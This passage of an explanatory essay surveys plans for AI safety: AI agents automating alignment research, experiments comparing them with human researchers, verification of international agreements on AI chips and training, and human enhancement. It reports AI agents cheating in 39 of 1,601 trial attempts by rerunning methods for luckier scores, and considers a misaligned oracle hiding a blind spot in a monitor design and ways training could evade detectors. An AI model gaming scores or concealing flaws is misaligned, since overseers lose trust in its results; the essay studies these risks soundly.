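In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that this counts in favour of narrower tasks. But he notes that frontier AIs have already read about psychology, computer security and alignment on the internet. Developers who wanted an AI ignorant of these subjects would have to train it very differently. Alignment work may therefore add little to the danger of an existing AI, though that AI may be dangerous anyway.

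Carlsmith aims for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which is a more modest goal than aligning a superintelligence. He reasons that if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this weaker AI, which would then do much of the remaining work faster. He thinks the weaker AI may be much easier to build, but acknowledges that others dispute this. He also suggests that some of the research may not need an AI with long-term goals or much awareness of its own situation, and such research would suit an oracle.

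How well people can check the research depends on its type. Carlsmith is most optimistic when the goal is to raise a clear number, such as a test score. He is fairly optimistic about ordinary science and mathematics, where people can run an experiment or check a proof. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only judge an argument by thinking about it. One example is whether good behaviour in today's AIs is evidence about a superintelligence.

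People have a poor record with such questions. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's remark that effective altruists spent ten years unable to decide whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano was right about alignment, although both were honest humans. An AI's arguments would come from "aliens who are possibly lying". Carlsmith proposes starting with a great deal of research that people can test, and using the results to find better ways of judging the rest.

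### Two experiments with the same model

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported an experiment on ten known failures of language models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model to score higher on three to five tests. Each attempt took about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.

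The score for each test was the share of the gap to perfection that the new method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model refused 60 per cent of harmful requests before training and 90 per cent afterwards, it closed three quarters of the gap to 100 per cent (0.3 / 0.4). Chen and colleagues combined the *n* test results using a geometric mean (the *n*th root of their product), so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

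The AIs found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the AIs had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost all cases, the retrained models also behaved better in longer conversations with an AI that tried to provoke the failure.

For seven of the failures, 28 human researchers also proposed methods. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the AIs took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the humans never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't improve them, whereas the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

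The AIs in the experiment were agents, but an oracle could do much of the same work. Each proposal was a program with a short written explanation, so a person could read it, run it on an isolated computer and return the score. The researchers caught the AIs cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the AI reran an old method to try for a luckier score, which people running the trials themselves would not have allowed.

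Anthropic's website gives the paper a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The words "well-characterized" in the other version's title matter because the AIs could improve only what somebody already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that failures that appear only after days of work would be much slower to study.

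Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model a task without a score. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. Claude had six days, $3,000 of credit and internet access to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

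They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, run hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every engineering problem without help. But they gave up their best ideas after small, badly designed tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals and concluded that no such method could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

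The agents also asked other AIs to review their drafts. These reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

This was a small experiment, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the same tasks. Still, the model used in both experiments did well in the earlier one, where a program could check whether it had succeeded, and badly in this one, where it had to decide what would count as success.

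An oracle would leave that decision to people, which may be an advantage. But Kirgis's reviewers had already spent months on the same questions and could easily see the faults. If an oracle answered a question nobody had studied, there would be no such reviewers. The experiment also can't show whether experts would catch a wrong but well-argued answer.

### Mistakes that look like good research

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such answers could lead to catastrophe even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train AIs partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't look for them. In other sciences, people can correct mistakes when later experiments fail, but in alignment they may discover a mistake only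 after they have released a dangerous AI.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are especially concerned about combining many results into one estimate of risk. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is wrong and makes them all miss the danger. The true risk is at least 5 per cent, about half a million times higher, even if each study reported its own uncertainty correctly.

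An oracle has this problem as much as an agent does, because the error is in the answer. Carlsmith's plan could reduce it, since researchers can test their methods on flaws planted in small models. But success would be weak evidence that the methods work on much more capable AIs, as it would be with flaws planted in molecular designs.

Even a perfect alignment method would protect people only from AIs whose makers used it. Careful developers might adopt it at once, and others might follow if it were cheap, but a developer who thought the danger was exaggerated could ignore it. Alignment research might do more to influence such developers by producing the convincing evidence of danger that Christiano hopes for.

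### What an agreement would have to measure

MIRI has largely given up hope that alignment research will succeed in time. In January 2024 it made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main policy goal. Such an agreement would need verification, because each country would fear that the others were cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, acknowledges that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argues that inspectors with access to data centres could often take their place.

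*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for such agreements and divides inspectors' work into three tasks: finding existing AI chips, following new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and making sure that monitored chips do only permitted work.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a small number of factories.

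Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It could match only about 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 powerful chips, but smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings.

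This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Suppose that each year, better algorithms halve the number of chips a dangerous project needs. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 310 in five years, far too few for satellites to find.

Limits on chips may therefore not last without limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of the code that trains AIs. Some are not ready for use. Checks on research would also intrude much more on people's lives than a sensor in a data centre, since researchers can have ideas anywhere.

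### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

An agreement might ban training more powerful AIs but let companies keep running the ones they have. Inspectors would then have to tell training from running on the same chips, preferably without seeing company secrets. Measuring a data centre's total power use would not be enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that climate simulations and financial models can look much like AI training on an electricity meter.

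More detailed measurements look promising. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single GPU and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program raised an alarm whenever the current later looked different. It caught every hidden period of training in the test, although it was given no examples of training beforehand. But when the operator secretly trained a model during the first recording, the program learned to treat training as normal and could miss it later without any sign of a problem. The test also used a small model, and the operator did not adapt his methods of hiding training to the detector.

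False alarms would be another problem at full scale. If a monitor raised one false alarm per chip per year, 20 million chips would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day.

Both sides also have to trust the equipment. A country will worry that a monitor built by its rival steals secrets, and the rival will worry about one the country built itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would copy all the traffic in and out of a group of chips and record it in a way both sides could later trust. The design is so far only an outline.

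These problems suit an oracle unusually well. Before any treaty depends on a proposed monitor, people can publish the design and repeatedly invite others to sneak a training run past it. Publication tells cheats what the monitor measures, but to evade a method like Kimpson's they would still have to imitate permitted work closely. A misaligned oracle could try to hide a blind spot in the design, but rival governments would be good at looking for one because each expects the other to cheat. The AI need not be much more capable than those of 2026, since human researchers came up with the existing designs on small budgets.

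Another specification gap is that a good monitor can still enforce a bad rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that inspectors might prove that a company trained its model with less than a fixed amount of computing, and the model might still be dangerous.

Governments also do not have to wait for better sensors. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), states that do not trust the monitors could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would work at every site the inspectors knew about, but it would also end the economic benefits of running AIs there. Better verification would mainly let countries that agree to stop dangerous training keep using the AIs they have. This could help negotiations a great deal, but it would not stop a government that refuses to sign.

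### How long would it take to make people smarter?

Some people who expect alignment to be too hard for today's researchers would rather make researchers more capable. According to Carlsmith, this is attractive because a human with a better brain would probably already have human-like values, which developers have to find a way to give an AI. The two main routes are whole-brain emulation and biological enhancement.

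In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system, which has 302 neurons. In 2024 a large collaboration published one for an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000. The number of neurons mapped doubled almost nine times in those 38 years. Reaching the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take another 19 doublings, or more than 80 years at the same rate.

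Two brains are a weak basis for a forecast, and progress could be much faster. AI already traces neurons through microscope images far more quickly than people can. In 2025 researchers published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, along with recordings of the activity of many of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. An oracle could help with this work without knowing much about human psychology or AI, at least in the early stages.

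But a map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes as the animal learns. Forty years after the worm's map appeared, nobody has a simulation that behaves like the worm in every respect. Researchers could check an emulated fly against real flies, and later compare an emulated person's answers with the original person's. But if the emulation were conscious, a failed test might cause suffering, and researchers could not treat the emulation like a faulty program.

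Biological enhancement faces a simpler delay if it starts with embryos, because the children must grow up before they can do research. Some companies already offer parents genetic predictions of their embryos' intelligence, though the predictions are imprecise. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2053. Enhancing adults would be quicker. Brain implants let some paralysed people control a computer, but nobody has shown that an implant or a gene therapy can make a healthy adult much better at research.

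Carlsmith notes that biologically enhanced people would still think and train at roughly human speed. A brain emulation might run faster, and its makers could copy it, so he considers emulation the only kind of enhancement that could keep up with AI. He supports careful work on both biological enhancement and emulation but thinks it would be unwise to rely on either, because most versions would need AI development to slow down considerably first. More intelligent researchers would not by themselves stop anyone who kept developing AI.

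### Can partial answers add up?

None of these answers could prevent every dangerous project without help from governments.

| Subject of the answers | Can people check them? | How capable must the AI be? | Would they stop other builders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Often, if a good test exists; poorly, if the answer is about far more capable AIs | Unknown, and perhaps close to the dangerous level for the hardest questions | No, unless the others use the results |
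| Verification | Mostly, by trying to cheat the monitor | Probably not much above the AIs of 2026 | Only if governments sign and enforce an agreement |
| Human enhancement | Yes, but it may take decades | Modest for mapping brains, unknown for a working emulation | No |

They could still achieve more together than separately, because an agreement provides time that the other two need. Suppose alignment would take human researchers 30 years, with three spent judging results and 27 on everything else. AI speeds up the other work, but people still do all the judging themselves. If rivals catch up in two years, as *AGI Ruin* predicts, the work will be late no matter how good the AI is, because the judging alone takes three. If an agreement holds for ten years, seven remain after the judging, and the AI only has to speed up the rest of the work about fourfold.

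In this example, the agreement and the AI would be enough only in combination. A weaker and safer oracle becomes more useful if the deadline is later, and a treaty doesn't have to last for generations if researchers use the time well. Human enhancement would help only if the agreement held for several decades or if emulation turned out to be much easier than it looks.

Safety research could also help governments agree to slow AI down. Experiments that reveal dangerous behaviour might persuade them to negotiate, and reliable monitors would make it less risky for them to sign an agreement. This is much closer to the gradual process that Christiano and Critch prefer than to a single pivotal act.

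Making AI safe and agreeing to slow it down can also conflict. Alignment researchers train and modify AIs, which a strict agreement might forbid. Chen's experiment took half an hour on one GPU, which should fall far below any limit, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is about rules for projects that use thousands of chips for months. But researchers will eventually want to test their methods on the largest models. Inspectors would then have to decide which experiments make AI safer and which make it more capable, even though some experiments will do both.
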